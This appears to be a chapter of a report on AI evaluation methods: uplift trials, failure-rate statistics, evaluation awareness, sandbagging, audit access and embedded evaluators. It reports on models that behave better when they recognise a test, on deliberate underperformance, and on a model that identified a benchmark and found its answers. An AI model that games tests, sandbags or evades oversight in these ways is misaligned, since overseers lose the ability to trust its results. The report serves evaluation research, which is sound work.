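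All these trials test whether a model can do the work alone. Most people use models as assistants, so another approach is to measure how much a model speeds up their work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

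The design avoids two problems with asking employees how much AI helps them. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could pick jobs that suited the AI, and models were randomly assigned, so the faster people could not choose the better one. But the figure compares two models, so it does not show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It also comes from one task with a result that is easy to measure.

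A speed-up on one task saves a smaller share of the time spent on a whole job. If a researcher spends eight hours of a 40-hour week on that task, cutting it to 4.4 hours saves 3.6 hours, or 9% of the week. The saved time may also be worth little if the script was already fast enough. For this reason, METR (2026) surveyed AI users about speed and value separately, defining value by what the users, their team or their managers would find valuable.

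METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this conclusion mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

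## What behaviour alone cannot settle, and what more access adds

Better benchmarks and trials on real work could remove many of the faults in today's scores, but testers would still see only a finite number of answers. Two models that answer every test question identically can differ on inputs nobody tried.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose models A and B are the same except that B writes insecure code whenever a request names a certain company. Unless a test prompt names that company, A and B get the same scores. Nobody can try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the prompts in any test.

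Testers can still limit how often a model fails, if they sample properly. If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, the chance that $n$ independent requests produce no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model completes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%, which could still mean 10,000 failures a day on a service that handles a million daily requests. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million trials without a failure.

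The rule holds only if the 300 requests are a random sample of those the model will get in use. Suppose one kind of work makes up a tenth of a model's requests, and the model fails on 20% of those and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2%. A random sample of 300 requests would show no failures only about once in 400 tries. But a test that left out that kind of work would never show a failure, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the failure rate was below 1%.

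### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognising that it is being tested. It breaks the condition even if the test covers the same topics as real use, because the model may treat the two differently. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of test requests and behaves well on all of them, but fails at a rate $p$ when it suspects nothing. Its failure rate in the test is $(1-a)p$, so a clean record shows only that

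$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

If the model recognises 90% of the 300 test requests, the limit rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises all of them, the test gives no limit.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, tried to measure this awareness by asking models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. The human comparison group reached 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

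Another method is to count how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1 to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Companies now report such figures in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the rate at about 13% of the conversations that an automated auditor held with the model. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn heads, tests models for deceptive behaviour. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.6, an early version mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. These rates depend heavily on the test, so they do not form a trend. They also probably understate how often models recognise tests, since a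 model can recognise one without mentioning it.

When a model doesn't say that it is being tested, researchers can look for signs of that awareness in its activations. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared these internal signs with direct answers in 11 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Manek used 203 pairs of prompts, each with a test version and a real-use version, and averaged a model's activations separately over all the test versions and all the real-use versions. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations. A probe scores any new text by how far its activations point in that direction.

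On 400 new items, half of them about testing, the probe's AUC ranged from 59% to 87% across the models. When Manek asked the same models to label the same items, they got between 48% and 77% right, where guessing would give 50%. The gap was biggest for the smallest Llama model, where the probe's AUC was 87% and the model labelled 51% of items correctly, though 40% of its replies were unusable. So a tester who only asks a model may miss information that is in its activations. But AUC and accuracy are different measures, and Manek reports the probe's result at each model's best layer, which raises the probe's score. The probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

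It is unclear whether larger models are generally more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues found in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that awareness grew with size along a smooth power law across 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Manek tested more sizes within each family and found no such pattern. In the Qwen family, the probe's AUC rose to 79% at 3 billion parameters, fell to 69% at 7 billion and then partly recovered. In the Gemma family, it fell steadily from 76% to 59%. We can infer little from these results about the leading commercial models, which have had far more of the kind of training that Hobbhahn links to test awareness.

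### Effects on behaviour scores and capability scores

Test awareness matters to a score only if it changes what the model does, and in tests of behaviour it does. Hobbhahn reports that removing test awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. Anthropic found something similar with Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test.

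The bias can also go the other way, making a model's test results look worse than its conduct in use. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. In open-weight models, the researchers find the activations associated with awareness of being tested, then push the model towards or away from that awareness and measure how its answers to safety-related tasks change. A tester with black-box access can make a test look more realistic, but cannot run this experiment because it requires access to the activations.

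Researchers know much less about how awareness of being tested affects capability scores. A model that thinks it is being watched can pass a test of good conduct by behaving well, but knowing that a task is a test doesn't give it the skill to repair a difficult program. Awareness could still raise a capability score if it led the model to try harder or to cheat. In March 2026, Anthropic described a case of cheating on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. Claude Opus 4.6 twice worked out which benchmark it was taking and found the answers. Two questions are less than 0.2% of the test, so the effect on the score was tiny. A model that did this more often could score much higher, and the gain would look like skill at searching.

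### Ability that a test does not bring out

Awareness of being tested could also lower a capability score if a model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this if it predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions or further training. A developer could also train a model to do badly on certain tests, perhaps to keep it below a threshold in a safety policy. Ordinary safety training can also lower scores, with no intention to deceive, if it teaches a model to give vague answers on a dangerous subject.

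Testers look for patterns that a lack of ability would not explain. A model may do much worse on one subject than its results on related subjects predict, or its written reasoning may discuss the consequences of a high score. A score below chance is especially informative. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers, and fewer than one test in a thousand would have 10 or fewer. A model that gets only 10 right has probably recognised many of the correct answers and avoided them. This check would miss a model that scored 40 when it could have scored 80, because 40 is still above chance.

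Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, can often bring out an ability that the model did not show in earlier tests. A few worked solutions contain too little information to teach a model organic chemistry, so if its chemistry score jumps after it trains on them, it probably had most of the knowledge already and the training changed how it used that knowledge.

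In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough. Recovery was less reliable without them, which is a serious limitation for tasks that the model can do but people cannot demonstrate.

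*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by the UK's AI Security Institute, set a harder task. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but sometimes improved the honest ones too. Fine-tuning is therefore better for measuring what a model can do than for showing that the model was hiding it. If scores stay low after fine-tuning, the model probably lacks the ability, but the examples may also have been poor or the training too short.

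### The argument that black-box audits are not enough

All of this supports the position Casper, Ezell and colleagues take in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An audit, unlike a leaderboard, is meant to support a judgement about whether a system is safe or lawful. Casper and colleagues argue that a collection of inputs and outputs gives little understanding of how a model will behave elsewhere, and that it can mislead because an auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately. For example, if a filter blocks a model's harmful answers, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't produce them. When a test finds a failure, the outputs alone seldom show its cause or how to fix it.

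White-box access helps most with untried inputs. With the weights, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output, and use them to search for a prompt that makes the model fail. Such a search might find the company name that triggers model B, but it might also miss it. An unsuccessful search therefore does not guarantee that no such prompt exists, though it is usually a much more demanding test than the same number of random prompts.

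Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, including the results of a company's own tests. An auditor who knows that a company had trouble with one kind of request can test that kind first.

### What each kind of access adds

Word probabilities help testers measure rare events. A tester would need about a million samples to see a reply whose chance is one in a million, but can calculate that chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the words in the reply. Each calculation covers only one exact wording, and a model can phrase dangerous advice in too many ways for anyone to add up all their probabilities.

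Fine-tuning access helps a tester determine whether a poor result came from missing ability or from the model's tendencies, and a company can offer it without handing over the weights. Access to activations lets a tester check whether the model seemed to recognise a test and rerun the test with that recognition suppressed.

Searchable training data can settle some disputes about memorisation. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in an OLMo model's training data that match parts of its answer word for word. It searches trillions of tokens, usually in seconds. With such a tool for Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's staff could have searched for the Astropy code comment that the model quoted, instead of inferring from the quotation that the model had trained on it. OLMoTrace finds only exact matches, so it misses paraphrases. A match also does not prove that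 the document caused the answer, since common phrases appear in many documents.

Some questions are about how a company uses and monitors its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, but a company's staff may use earlier versions for months. Some of the worst risks arise in that period, for example if a model tampers with the training of its successor. Apollo Research adds that testing the final version could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. How dangerous a model is also depends on whether anyone monitors it and what they do when it misbehaves, which outsiders can't learn by sending prompts through an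 API.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material, understand its systems nearly as well as it does, and publish reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

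Three weeks later METR published two documents based on what it calls high access. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it read a private version of Anthropic's August report and extensive other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR used the company's private records to judge whether they had crossed it, which a regulator might want to know even if the risk was low.

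The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR had not found the limits of Claude Mythos 5 with its tasks, and in June it wanted more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer to reach a confident view of the model. In September it made observations about Mythos 5.2, using API access and some information from Anthropic. When it published those observations in November, it referred readers to the *Independent Assessment* for a broader understanding "based on much more internal information".

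More access did not remove the uncertainty. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly unsure about it. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it lists the kinds of evidence affected. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement on points that nobody outside the two organisations can check.

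### A narrower arrangement at OpenAI

The word "embedded" covers very different amounts of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announces a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from past training runs, and some of OpenAI's private tests for deception and manipulation.

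This should help show how well the company's own tests detect bad behaviour, which outsiders can't determine. But Transluce says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access. It can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

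NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing". An evaluator can't request a record without knowing it exists. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

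### Objections to relying on wider access

Methods for studying a model's internals are still immature. Manek's probes distinguished test prompts from real ones only moderately well in some models, and the auditing game's investigators could not reliably pick out the underperforming models even when they could examine the internals. Access to company records is also of limited use if nobody agrees on how to interpret them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra would rather have companies make the evidence public so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards,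 which private access for a few evaluators does little to help.

Each additional organisation with access is also another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an address METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. On-site work on company equipment reduces this risk, as Casper and colleagues suggested in 2024, but it gives the company more control over what evaluators see.

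*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access carries fewer such risks and should be the minimum for any audit, because its results come from the system itself and not from a description of it. Testers also have to check other evidence against the model's behaviour. If a probe indicates that a model is hiding its skill at chemistry, they still have to get it to solve chemistry problems, and if the company's records describe a safeguard, they have to try to get past it.
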